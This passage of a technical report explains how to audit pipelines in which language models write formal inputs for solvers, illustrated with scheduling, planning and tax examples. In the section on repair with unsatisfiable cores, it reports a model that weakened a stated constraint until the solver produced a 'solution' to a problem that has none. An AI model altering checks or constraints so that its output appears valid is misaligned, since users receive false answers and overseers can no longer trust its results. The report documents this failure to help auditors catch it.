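Equivalence with a reference shows that a formal input is correct only if the reference is correct, and people make some of the same mistakes as models. For example, the two faulty problem files in the UMBC course slides contain the same kinds of error as GPT-4's first file for P1.

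Two faulty files are too few to estimate how often people make such errors, but larger collections have faults too. Kim and colleagues removed eight of the 203 problems they took from FOLIO (about 4%) because they were faulty. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun and colleagues criticize existing planning datasets for taking many domains from public code repositories without matching problem files, and for often using references that nobody had carefully verified.

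An error rate of a few percent in the references matters more as models improve. A 4% error rate barely changes the conclusion when a model matches 25% of the references, but when a model matches 96%, faulty references could account for all the remaining mismatches, and the auditor has to read each one to find out. A model could also match a faulty reference by making the same mistake, which the score would count as a success.

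### Which problems produce more errors

The studies agree most clearly that models do worse when a description leaves more for them to work out. Zuo and colleagues found that abstract descriptions were especially hard for models. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) found that performance fell as descriptions became more natural, although changing individual words made little difference.

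Rosa and colleagues' results for Gripper show that wording can matter more than the domain. Without a worked example, the pipeline accepted none of GPT-4.1-mini's files for Planetarium's Gripper problems, but it accepted 84% for the same domain in AutoPlanBench, whose descriptions are close to a list of facts. A Planetarium description may mention only how many balls the grippers hold and that the rest are in the first room. GPT-4.1-mini has to infer where each ball is and which gripper is free. These are the facts the reviewing model most often flagged.

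Informal wording is less of a problem when the model has little to write. Balyo and colleagues' testers wrote informally, yet the models handled at least 92% of their goals correctly. A goal usually has only a few facts, and the models didn't have to write the starting state because it came from the game.

Longer problems give the model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each fact right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a file with 18 facts is entirely right 83% of the time, but one with 60 facts only 55% of the time. Zuo and colleagues found that problems with many facts were harder. The effect doesn't appear in short ordering puzzles. Ramírez and Alvarez's pipeline with repairs stayed above 90% with three, five or seven objects. Xu and colleagues' system improved with more objects, because it often misidentified the type of problem when the puzzle was very short.

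Errors are also more common on problems that need richer notation. With GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues' system scored 99.4% on ProntoQA and 94.7% on ProofWriter, which both use simple rules, but 69.1% on FOLIO, which needs full first-order logic. FOLIO's more varied language and some faulty problems may also explain part of the gap. In *ALPSBench*, fewer files parsed in the hard domains, the ones that needed "for all" statements and conditional effects.

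A model's familiarity with a domain can help or hurt. Zuo and colleagues found that models did worse on the less common Floor Tile domain once the comparison ignored types. But familiarity probably caused the unwanted types in Gripper, because most published versions of that domain declare types and the models followed those versions instead of the file in the prompt. If a company uses its own variant of a well-known domain, an auditor should include test problems that depend on how it differs from the standard version, which the model may write from memory.

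## Which checks catch a wrong formal input when the solver reports no error?

Several checks can find silent errors without a reference answer, but each misses some kinds of error. A second translation can expose mistakes the model makes only some of the time, and a solver can find premises that contradict each other. But if the model leaves out the same condition every time, the auditor can find the omission only by comparing the formal input with the user's request.

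| Check | Error it can find | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the formula back and formalize it again | Meaning that changes along the way | A condition missing from the first formula |
| Compare several translations | Mistakes that vary between attempts | A misreading that all of them share |
| Discard translations without exactly one answer | A missing fact that leaves the question open | A wrong translation that gives one answer |
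| Try to prove "false" | Contradictory premises | Any mistake that causes no contradiction |
| Extract an unsatisfiable core | A constraint that wrongly rules out every solution | A missing constraint |
| Restrict what the model may write | A conclusion entered as a fact | A false fact of a permitted kind |
| Change one detail in the request | A detail that the model ignores | The same misreading before and after the change |

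### Translating the formula back

In a round-trip check, the model formalizes the request, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and formalizes the new text. A solver then looks for values that make one formula true and the other false. If none exist, the formulas are equivalent. If s is the start time of a two-hour meeting and the formulas are s + 2 ≤ 12 and s + 2 < 12, the solver would find s = 10, where the meeting ends exactly at 12:00.

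Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested roundtrip verification on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Every prompt included a fixed list of predicates so that two formulas would not differ only in their predicate names. Depending on the model and the type of law, 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules passed the check before any repairs.

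The round trip can't catch any mistake the model makes in the first step if the second and third steps are accurate, because those steps don't use the original request. If the model leaves out Ana's appointment, an accurate back-translation will leave it out too: "The meeting starts at 9:00 or later and ends by 12:00." Formalizing this sentence gives the same two lines, so the check passes.

A disagreement is therefore direct evidence of a mistake in the second or third step, not the first. It can still be a useful warning, because a rule that is hard to translate back was probably hard to formalize too.

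A small human check suggests that many of the warnings are false. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had a detail wrong. With so few rules, the difference between 1 in 14 and 3 in 11 could be chance.

Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to judge whether each back-translated text contradicted the original rule or was unrelated to it. Before repairs, the model flagged 24.1% of the rules that failed the round trip and 15.1% of those that passed. After repairs, it flagged failing rules 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as passing ones. But a bad back-translation can affect both the round-trip result and the model's judgment, so the gap is only weak evidence about the original formulas.

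When two formulas disagreed, a model decided which step had gone wrong and revised it, for up to three rounds. With Claude, these repairs raised the number of passing traffic rules from 67 to 128. But 55% of Claude's diagnoses placed the error in the third step, and revising that step doesn't change the original formula. An auditor should therefore ask for the pass rate both before and after repairs.

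Comparing the back-translated text with the original text, instead of comparing two formulas, can reveal an omission. *FMC* (2025) describes a system that does this for mathematical competition problems. In Ana's case, the appointment would be in the original text but not in the back-translation. The disadvantage is that a language model has to make the comparison, because a solver can't read the texts. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) applies the idea to statements about program code. The texts are compared clause by clause in both directions, which can reveal additions as well as omissions.

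A model may also hide a mistake in a formula when it translates the formula back into a sentence. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* avoids this by using a rule-based program for the translation, then calculating how similar each sentence is to the original. This measure is crude, since "b3 is on b5" and "b5 is on b3" contain the same words.

### Comparing several translations

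A pipeline can also translate the same request several times and have a solver compare the results, as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do. The solver should compare individual lines as well as whole formulas. Suppose one translation of Ana's original request has the correct deadline of 12 and another has 11. Both translations are unsatisfiable, so no value of s makes one true and the other false, and the solver would find them equivalent. Comparing only the deadlines reveals the difference, because s = 10 meets one but not the other.

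Repetition removes mistakes that vary, but not mistakes that recur. Suppose a model misreads 4% of requests in the same way every time and makes a random slip in 10% of its other translations. In the worst case, every slip produces the same wrong formula. The share of requests for which all the translations agree on a wrong formula is then:

- one translation: 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 13.6%
- two translations: 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1² ≈ 5.0%
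- three translations: 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1³ ≈ 4.1%

More translations will never bring the figure below 4%. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, prove a similar limit for majority votes. Let β be the share of questions on which the model is more likely than not to give one particular wrong answer. If the right answer is more likely than not on every other question, and the votes on each question are independent, the error rate approaches β as the number of votes grows.

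One system translates each question twice and answers only if both translations give the same result. On legal questions that require several steps, it scored 97.1% with the model K3, compared with 87.9% for the best method without a solver. With DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to repeat their mistakes, it scored 7.9 points lower than the best method without a solver. On the contract questions in ContractNLI, 252 of DeepSeek's wrong answers passed the agreement test.

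Using two different models may reduce shared errors, but an unclear sentence can mislead both. The models can also disagree without either being wrong, because some requests, like the one about the nurses' training session, have two reasonable readings.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's written reasoning step by step. It translates each step into Prolog twice, once directly and once after rewriting the step in stricter wording to bring out hidden assumptions. If the two programs differ widely, the system attributes the problem to the translation rather than to the reasoning.

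On 240 examples that people had checked, the system scored an F1 of 70.7 at telling sound from faulty reasoning, higher than the other methods tested. The score fell when Cui and colleagues removed the part that separates translation errors from reasoning errors. They also report that feedback reduced translation errors from 20.1% to almost zero, but they define these as syntax failures in Prolog, so the figure doesn't show how many silent errors the comparison found.

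### Discarding translations without exactly one answer

Ni and colleagues filter out bad translations by relying on the fact that a multiple-choice question has exactly one correct answer. Their system drafts several plans for formalizing a question and writes a program from each. A solver tests every answer option against each program. The system discards any program that doesn't leave exactly one option, then chooses the answer by a vote among the remaining programs.

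Suppose the problem is to find a key that is in the drawer, the coat or the car, given that it is not in the drawer and not in the car. If the model leaves out "not in the car", the coat and the car both remain possible, so the system discards the program. But if the model writes "not in the coat" instead of "not in the car", only the car remains possible, and the program's answer counts as a vote for the car even though the key is in the coat.

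With GPT-4, the system answered 78.43% of the AR-LSAT questions correctly without fallback answers, compared with 53.25% for the best earlier solver pipeline in the comparison. The improvement combines the effects of drafting, discarding and voting. The filter is also unsuitable for many ordinary requests. For example, a user who asks for free meeting times may have several, and a faithful translation should allow all of them.

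### Trying to prove "false"

A prover can derive anything from contradictory premises, including the statement "false". *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* describes a system that tests for contradictions by replacing the conclusion with "False" and running the prover. If the prover finds a proof, the premises contradict each other, and a model revises them. This test would catch the earlier file that stated "(x and y) and not x" about the key.

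The premises may be contradictory even if the prover finds no proof, because the prover may have run out of time. A contradiction may also come from the user's own text, and a faithful translation should then preserve it.

Many silent errors cause no contradiction. The axiom "all animals are mammals" is false but consistent, so a check for contradictions misses it. The same system therefore has a language model compare each "all" and "some" with general knowledge. People examined samples of the formal files for such mistakes and found DeepSeek-V3 error rates of 16%, 35% and 38% on three datasets in a version without this comparison. The rates were 11%, 15% and 27% in a version with the comparison but without syntax repair.

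With DeepSeek-V3, the share of explanations that the prover eventually accepted changed by at most three percentage points when the comparison was removed. An auditor who looked only at successful proofs would probably have missed the extra errors.

### What "no solution" can mean

When a solver finds no solution, the user may have asked for something impossible, or the formal input may be stricter than the request. "Unsatisfiable" is the correct result for that input in both cases, so the auditor has to find out which constraints conflict.

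An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that already cannot all hold. It is minimal if removing any one of them ends the conflict. The simplest way to find a minimal core is to delete constraints one at a time:

1. Start with the full set of constraints.
2. Remove one constraint and run the solver on the rest.
3. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, leave that constraint out. Otherwise, put it back.
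4. Do the same for every other constraint. Those that remain form a minimal core.

In one version of the meeting problem, Ana is busy from 9:00 to 10:00 and the model has added the constraint s = 9. The faithful constraints allow a start at 10:00, but the added one makes the file unsatisfiable.

| Constraint removed | Verdict on the rest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 9 | Unsatisfiable | Leave out |
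| s + 2 ≤ 12 | Unsatisfiable | Leave out |
| s + 2 ≤ 9 or s ≥ 10 | Satisfiable, with s = 9 | Put back |
| s = 9 | Satisfiable, with s = 10 | Put back |

The core consists of Ana's appointment and s = 9. The user never asked for 9:00, so s = 9 is the mistake. In the original problem, where Ana is busy from 10:00 to 11:00, the core contains all three lines, and each is faithful, so there really is no slot.

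If every constraint in a core is faithful, the user's problem has no solution, even if the rest of the file contains mistakes. The user's other constraints can only rule out more possibilities.

A core cannot reveal a missing constraint, and a satisfiable file has no core. A file may also contain several separate conflicts. The deletion procedure finds only one of them, so the auditor has to repeat it after each correction. The order of deletion can affect which conflict it finds.

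An auditor can apply the same procedure to the goals of a planning problem. If the file for P1 lacks `(on-table b1)`, deleting goals one at a time leaves only the goal "b1 on b2", which suggests checking the facts about those two blocks. The method works only with a planner that can prove that no plan exists.

### Using cores to repair translations

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested whether cores help a model correct its own formal input. The study used 77 problems in seven domains: graph coloring, knapsack, team assignment, seating, timetabling, duty scheduling and Latin squares. Fourteen had no solution, and the correct response was to report this. A separate program determined the right answers.

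The models wrote their input for clingo, an answer set solver, and could revise it up to three times. In one version, they received only the solver's message, such as "no answer set". In the other, when the solver returned "unsatisfiable", they also received a minimal core and were told to correct any constraint that misstated the problem, or to leave the file unchanged if the problem really had no solution.

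The main model was gemma4:31b, an open model.

| Method | Correct, of 77 | Invented solutions, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57 (74.0%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 76 (98.7%) | 0 |
| Solver, no repair | 65 (84.4%) | 0 |
| Solver, repair with the solver's message | 68 (88.3%) | 0 |
| Solver, repair with the core | 69 (89.6%) | 0 |

Without repair, the solver route got every problem right in six domains but none in duty scheduling. Scheduling requires counting across a whole group to ensure that every day has enough workers and nobody works too many shifts. With cores, the model got a third of the scheduling problems right.

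One scheduling problem involved six workers and five days. The unsatisfiable core contained the staffing requirement for the last day and the six limits on individual workers. The model identified its version of the staffing requirement as stricter than the text's and relaxed it. Sarkar notes that another prompt or a worked example might also reduce the scheduling failures.

Sarkar describes chain-of-thought as matching the solver route on accuracy, but chain-of-thought got seven more problems right than the best solver version. The solver route did better only in graph coloring, where chain-of-thought gave two connected nodes the same color in a 90-node problem. The case for the solver therefore depends less on its accuracy than on its ability to prove that a solution is optimal or that none exists.

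Cores made a much larger difference with the weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It invented solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems (79%) when it received only the solver's message, but to just one (7%) when it had the core.

One of these problems was to color four nodes, all connected to each other, with only three colors. After reading that there was no answer set, the model weakened the rule that connected nodes must have different colors, and the solver returned a coloring that broke the original rule. When the feedback identified that rule as the conflict, the model left it unchanged, and the system correctly reported that no solution existed.

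With only 14 impossible problems, the true rate with cores could be as high as about one in three. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the core itself, because only the message with the core explicitly allowed the model to leave the file unchanged. A third message with that permission but no core would have separated the two effects.

DeepSeek-V3.2 invented no solutions when it answered directly, so the repair loop seems to have caused the problem. Each "no answer set" message prompted another change, and the loop ended once the solver found a solution. If a repair turns an unsatisfiable file into a satisfiable one, the auditor should check which constraint the model removed or weakened. gemma4:31b was the only model that never invented a solution to an impossible problem when using the solver, although Sarkar writes that the solver route never does this.

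### Restricting what the model may write

A developer can prevent some errors by limiting which statements the model may enter as facts. Li and colleagues separate the predicates that describe the source text from those that only a rule can establish. Suppose a rule gives tenants their deposit back if they have paid the rent and given notice. The model is allowed to enter that Eva paid and gave notice, but the software rejects "Eva gets her deposit back" as a fact because the solver must derive it from the rule.

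This prevents the model from entering such a conclusion as an axiom, but the model could still falsely write that Eva gave notice. The restriction is guaranteed only if the software enforces it. In the original runs on the multi-step legal questions, it was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues later tested software enforcement by adding forbidden conclusions to stored model output.

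The system has a language model compare the facts behind an answer with the source text to catch false facts of a permitted kind. On the contract questions, this check withheld 63 of DeepSeek's 252 wrong answers that had passed the agreement test, along with 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld more correct answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128). Li and colleagues warn that the checking model may share the misreading that produced the fact.

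### Changing one detail in the request

An auditor can test whether a line in the formal input depends on the right part of the request by changing one detail, having the model formalize the request again, and comparing the two formal inputs. If the deadline for Ana's meeting moves from 12:00 to 13:00, the second line should change from s + 2 ≤ 12 to s + 2 ≤ 13, and the other lines should stay the same.

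If changing the deadline in the problem text doesn't change the formal input, the model has ignored the deadline or taken the number from somewhere else, such as a worked example in the prompt. If other lines change as well, the translation is unstable. This test can find an omission that both a round trip and repeated translation miss. For example, if the model always ignores Ana's appointment, moving the appointment won't change the file.

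A model may use different names each time it formalizes a request, so the auditor should fix the vocabulary and have a solver compare the matching lines. It also helps to formalize the original request several times first, to see how much the files vary when nothing has changed.

Comparing the solver's verdicts for the two deadlines provides a second test. A later deadline can only add possible starting times, so if the verdict changes from "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable", at least one translation is wrong. In Ana's original problem, the verdict should change from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable", because a deadline of 13:00 allows the meeting to start at 11:00.

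A misreading that affects both versions will pass the test. Suppose the model reverses the order of the blocks whenever it writes a goal. If the auditor changes "b3 on b5" to "b2 on b5", the right line in the file will change, but its blocks will still be in the wrong order. The test can also take a lot of work, since covering a file with 18 independent facts requires at least 18 changes.

### Model judges

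Several of these checks rely on a language model to decide whether a text and a formula have the same meaning, and the wording of the prompt can change the result considerably. Amrollahi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which step of a failed round trip had gone wrong first. When they told it to check the steps in order, it picked the first step in 84% of the traffic cases and 96% of the wildlife cases. When they told it to consider all the steps together, it picked the first step in 9% and 16% of the same cases.

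A judge from another developer may do better. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 still did the translations and repairs, the share of rules that passed after repair rose from 82.7% to 90.7% for traffic and from 78.9% to 94.7% for wildlife. A pass means only that the two formulas agree, so these figures don't measure how often Claude's diagnoses were right. In a separate check on Claude's own translations, a person agreed with its diagnosis in 7 of 11 cases.

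Studies by Rosa and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues showed that judges also make mistakes when they only have to compare a formal input with a text. A judge's approval is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor has tested that judge, with the same prompt, on similar files.

### What a human reviewer should read

Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the annotators' disagreements in the contract study showed, and long files are harder to check. The vocabulary for the Texas laws has close to 200 predicates, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check such translations by hand at scale.

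For some verdicts, the reviewer needs to check only part of the formal input. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* describes a system that keeps only the axioms its prover used in the proof. If a file has 40 premises and the proof uses three, the reviewer can compare those three and the conclusion with the request. If all four are faithful to the request, the conclusion follows from it, and mistakes in the other 37 premises don't matter. For an "unsatisfiable" verdict, the reviewer can check the unsatisfiable core in the same way.

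The reviewer also needs to see any assumptions that the core leaves out. Sarkar's system lists only constraints in a core and keeps the facts and each variable's allowed values fixed, so a wrong number among the facts could cause the conflict without appearing in the core. The shortcut also works only in logics where new premises never cancel a conclusion. In an answer set program, a rule may apply because some fact is absent, so a missing fact can change the conclusions.

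For a "satisfiable" verdict or a plan, the reviewer has to check for missing conditions as well, because a solution must meet every condition in the request. If the model left out Ana's appointment, no line in the file would look wrong. The reviewer should start from the request and look for the line that matches each condition. Comparing the solution itself with the request is often easier. A reviewer doesn't need to read any formulas to see that a two-hour meeting at 9:00 clashes with Ana's appointment.

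## How would an audit of a whole pipeline be carried out?

An auditor would first establish who or what wrote each part of the formal input. The auditor would then confirm that the records are complete, replay every case, and have experts compare a random sample of requests with their formal inputs. Computers can do most of this with little human effort. The experts' reading takes the most work, and the number of cases they read limits how low an error rate the audit can support.

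### The tax study

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests pipelines in which a model writes a program in the language Prolog and a Prolog engine calculates how much tax a person owes. It uses 100 cases from SARA, a set of made-up taxpayers and questions based on nine lightly edited sections of US tax law. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reprints a SARA case in which Alice was paid $39,212 in 2017 and Bob had no income. They married on February 3 of that year and filed separately, and Alice owes $6,621 in tax.

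People had already translated all the sections and cases in SARA into Prolog. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that Prolog answers every SARA question correctly with these translations.

Jurayj and colleagues gave the models different amounts of work. In one version, the model read the law and the case and calculated the tax itself. In another, it translated both the law and the facts of the case into Prolog. In the third, it translated only the facts, and the engine combined them with the human translation of the law. The prompt for this version also contained the five other cases that a smaller model had selected as most similar, along with their human translations.

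The pipelines gave no answer if the program failed to run properly or took more than 10 seconds, so every answer came from a Prolog run. A stricter version also gave no answer unless two separately generated programs produced the same amount. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

To price the errors, Jurayj and colleagues assigned a cost to each case:

- If the answer was too high, the cost was the amount overpaid.
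- If it was too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true tax, the cost was 20% of the shortfall, based on a US tax penalty.
- If there was no answer, the cost was $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes.
- In all other cases, the cost was zero.

The average cost is the break-even price, which is what a company would have to charge per customer if it paid for its own mistakes.

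| Model | What the model does | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | Writes facts only, two programs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
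| GPT-4.1 | Writes facts only, two programs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

The paper's discussion gives the lowest price, $15.78, for the version with two programs, but its results table lists that price for a single program. Requiring two programs to agree made GPT-5's pipeline more expensive. With one program, five missing answers at $270 each add $13.50 to the average, and wrong answers add the remaining $2.28. With two programs, missing answers add $27.00 and wrong answers still add $2.28, so the three wrong answers that the second program removed had apparently cost nothing under the formula.

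By the same calculation, GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers cost about $23,449 in total, compared with $228 for GPT-5's nine. Requiring agreement reduced GPT-4.1's total to $228 as well, so a few of its errors must have caused nearly all the cost. An auditor who only counted errors would have rated GPT-4.1 slightly above GPT-5.

The formula gives too little weight to errors that make an answer too low. It assigns a cost of $4,900 to a tax bill that is $4,900 too high, but no cost to one that is $4,900 too low, even though the taxpayer still owes the difference. An auditor should therefore check whose losses a price includes before relying on it.

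### Fixing the boundary

Suppose a company sells the version in which the model writes only the facts, and it received 30,000 tax returns last year. The company and all the figures about it below are invented.

| Part of the work | Who or what supplies it | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rules in Prolog | People, once per tax year | A tax lawyer compares them with the law |
| Worked examples in the prompt | People write them, and a model selects five | Experts look for details copied from an example |
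| Facts of the case in Prolog | The model, for every return | Experts compare a sample with the customers' descriptions |
| Amount of tax | The Prolog engine | The auditor replays every case |
| Message to the customer | A program or the model | A program compares it with the engine's amount |

This boundary determines how much the experts have to read. In *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal and policy problems that includes SARA, the tax law averages 6,118 tokens and a case description 83. A lawyer checks the rules once if people write them, but if the model writes them again for every return, each return in the sample needs a legal review as well as a check of its facts.

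### Confirming the records and replaying the cases

The company gave 28,500 answers and declined 1,500 returns. The auditor checks that each answer has its own record of a Prolog run. If there were only 28,200 records, 300 answers would have no documented source, and the model might have calculated them itself. The auditor also checks the declined returns, because somebody may have added a fallback that isn't in the company's product description.

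The auditor can then replay all 28,500 runs. With a limit of 10 seconds each, this takes at most about 79 hours on one computer, so sampling is unnecessary. Prolog doesn't normally produce a certificate, but running the same programs on a different Prolog engine can reveal bugs in the first one.

### How many cases the experts should read

The auditor should draw the sample at random from the complete list of answered returns. If the company chose the cases, the arithmetic below would not apply.

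Let *p* be the share of returns with an error. The chance that *n* randomly drawn returns contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For *n* = 300, *p* is 0.99%. If 1% or more of the returns had errors, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simpler formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, in which the upper bound is about 3/*n* for more than 30 cases.

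| Returns read | Errors found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

In the tax study, for example, GPT-4.1's pipeline gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones when it answered only if its Prolog result matched the amount the model had calculated directly. It left the other 53 cases unanswered, and the upper bound on its error rate is still about 6%. Even a perfect score on all 100 SARA cases would give a bound of 3%. That bound would not apply to real customers, because people wrote the cases by hand instead of drawing them at random from tax returns.

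The formula also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they miss one in five, the bound for 300 clean returns rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

### Rare but costly cases

A random sample can easily miss a serious problem with an uncommon type of return. Say that 1% of the company's answered returns come from households with very high incomes, that the pipeline gets half of these wrong, and that each mistake costs $8,000. A sample of 300 would include about three such returns. If every other return were right, there would be a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of finding no error, even though the mistakes would cost an average of $40 per answered return.

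The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each type of return where mistakes are expensive. The invented results might look like this:

| Type of return | Share of all returns | Wrong amounts in sample | Average cost of an error | Cost per return, averaged over all customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 3 of 300 | $100 | $0.99 |
| Very high income | 1% | 50 of 100 | $8,000 | $40.00 |

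To find the overall error rate, the auditor weights each sample's error rate by that type's share of all returns: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%. Combining the samples without weighting would give 53 errors in 400 returns, or 13%, which is far too high because the auditor deliberately read so many unusual returns. The high-income returns account for about a third of the errors but 98% of the cost.

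The auditor should sort the returns using the customers' own documents instead of the model's Prolog facts. If the model dropped a zero from a large income, its facts would put that return in the ordinary group.

### Comparing requests with formal input

For each sampled return, an expert compares the customer's description with the facts that the model wrote. In simplified notation, the facts about Alice and Bob are:

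```
paid(alice, 39212, 2017).
paid(bob, 0, 2017).
married(alice, bob, date(2017, 2, 3)).
files_separately(alice, 2017).
files_separately(bob, 2017).
```

Dou and colleagues had reviewers check that each Prolog program included every legally relevant condition, preserved the facts without giving away the answer, ran without warnings, and produced the right answer. Software can check the last two when the right answer is known, so experts should spend their time on the first two. They should also judge the facts before they see whether the program's answer is right, because a right answer could make them less careful.

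A language model is a poor substitute for the expert when checking translations into logic. In tests described in *FOL-Proof* (2026), two models acting as judges rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of incorrect translations.

The experts also calculate the tax independently. If they used only the company's Prolog rules, a mistake in the rules would affect both amounts and nobody would notice it. For the 300 ordinary returns, the invented results are:

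| | Right amount | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful facts | 286 | 1 |
| Unfaithful facts | 11 | 2 |

Only 1% of the amounts are wrong, but 13 of the 300 returns (4.3%) have unfaithful facts. In 11 of these, the customer got the right amount anyway. This could happen to Alice and Bob if the model wrote that they married in 2016 instead of 2017. They would still count as married at the end of 2017, so Alice's tax for that year would not change. But if she later asked about 2016, the program would wrongly treat her as married.

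The auditor should report these 11 returns separately from the wrong amounts, because the same mistakes could change the tax under next year's rules.

Existing reference programs may contain such errors too. Dou and colleagues kept a generated program as a reference only if it ran and gave the right answer, but people reviewed only some of the programs.

### Finding the first step that went wrong

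Each wrong amount needs a cause, or the company won't know what to repair. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) assigns a failure to the earliest step whose error ultimately caused it. *HPFA* (2026) uses a definition that an auditor can test, which is the earliest step whose correction can lead to the right result. In a solver pipeline, the auditor can correct one part and run the rest again:

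1. Run the expert's facts with the company's rules. If the amount is now right, the model's facts were at fault.
2. If it is still wrong, have the tax lawyer work through the rules that the program used. A mistake there puts the fault in the human translation of the law.
3. If the facts and rules are both right, look for a bug in the Prolog engine.
4. If the engine's amount was right but the customer received another one, the fault is in the message.

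On SARA, the human-written rules and facts together always give the right answer, so GPT-5's nine wrong answers in the facts-only version should come from the facts it wrote.

A return can contain several faults. If a rule and a fact are both wrong, correcting only one may not be enough. The auditor should record both faults but count the return as a rule fault, because people wrote the rules before the model wrote the facts. A wrong fact can also come from the worked examples. If the model seems to have copied a detail from one, the auditor can check by having the model translate the return several times with that example and several times without it.

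Dou and colleagues studied a setting where the models wrote both rules and facts, and sorted the errors by cause in hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in every attempt. For tax amounts, with worked examples in the prompt, 42% of the failures came from wrong facts, 31% from the wrong rule, 22% from calculations or thresholds and 6% from programming mistakes. The calculation errors came from the formulas the model wrote, which Prolog then carried out. For questions about housing law, at least 93% of the failures came from the wrong rule. A company that moves its pipeline into a new field therefore can't assume that the same types of error will be the most common there.

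Software can suggest which step caused a failure, but not reliably. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best method named the right step 50.0% of the time. The methods were tested on records of several AI agents working together, where finding the cause is probably harder than in a pipeline with a few fixed steps.

### When the result stops being valid

An audit result applies only to the model, prompt, rules and software that produced the sampled returns. The tax study shows how much changing the model can matter. When the models calculated the tax directly, DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained for long reasoning, got 74 cases right and V3 got 22. When they wrote facts for Prolog, R1 got 40 right and V3 got 78. A company that switched its pipeline from V3 to R1 for the better reasoning would have nearly halved its number of right answers.

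Changing the prompt can have just as large an effect. On Dou and colleagues' hard cases, adding worked examples raised o3's accuracy on airline baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%, but lowered it on tax amounts from 44.4% to 15.2%. There were only 35 hard tax cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The effect of even a minor model update can depend on the prompt. Replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 reduced accuracy on the baggage cases from 40.2% to 2.5% when the prompt had no examples, but raised it from 52.3% to 77.9% when the prompt included them. Dou and colleagues had selected the hard cases partly because GPT-5.2 failed on them, which may exaggerate the drop but can't explain the improvement.

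Replaying old cases won't reveal such changes, because a replay uses the formal input that the old model wrote. After an update, the auditor should have the new pipeline translate the sampled returns again. The experts then need to review only the facts that differ from a version they have already approved. The auditor also needs a new random sample, since the developers may have adjusted the new prompt to work on the old cases.

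### What the auditor needs access to

| Access | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Submitting test cases and reading the answers | How often answers are right when the correct amount is known, and when the pipeline declines |
| Stored formal input, rules and raw solver output | Whether the facts are faithful, and whether a replay gives the same amount |
| Signed execution records | Whether the solver ran for each answer |
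| A test copy of the pipeline | Whether changing one part changes the result |
| The full list of returns and the customers' descriptions | How common errors are among real customers |

Much of this information is confidential, so the auditor may have to work on the company's premises or use descriptions after the company has removed the names. Removing names must not change any fact that affects the tax.

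An auditor who can see only the outputs can still learn how the product handles defective requests. Sadowski and Chudziak tested six models, without a solver, on altered SARA cases. In Alice's case, they contradicted the statement that the couple filed separately by adding that the couple filed jointly, so the right response was to give no amount. Across 108 contradictory cases, the four models most accurate on normal cases returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. When the researchers removed a necessary number, such as Alice's income, these models almost never returned the original answer, although some gave $0 instead of declining.

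Repeating the same question was a weak test for contradictions. Checking whether three answers differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions for these four models, while asking them to check the facts caught 75% to 83%. Most of the models ran at settings that reduce variation, so repetition might work better at other settings. But a consistent answer is not evidence that the product detected the contradiction.

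If a solver pipeline returned $6,621 for the contradictory case, the auditor would know that it should have declined the request but didn't. The auditor couldn't tell from the output whether the model left out the new statement, or wrote both statements and the program used only one. The auditor also can't tell from outputs which correct amounts rest on wrong facts, as 11 do in the invented sample.

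### Logging under the EU AI Act

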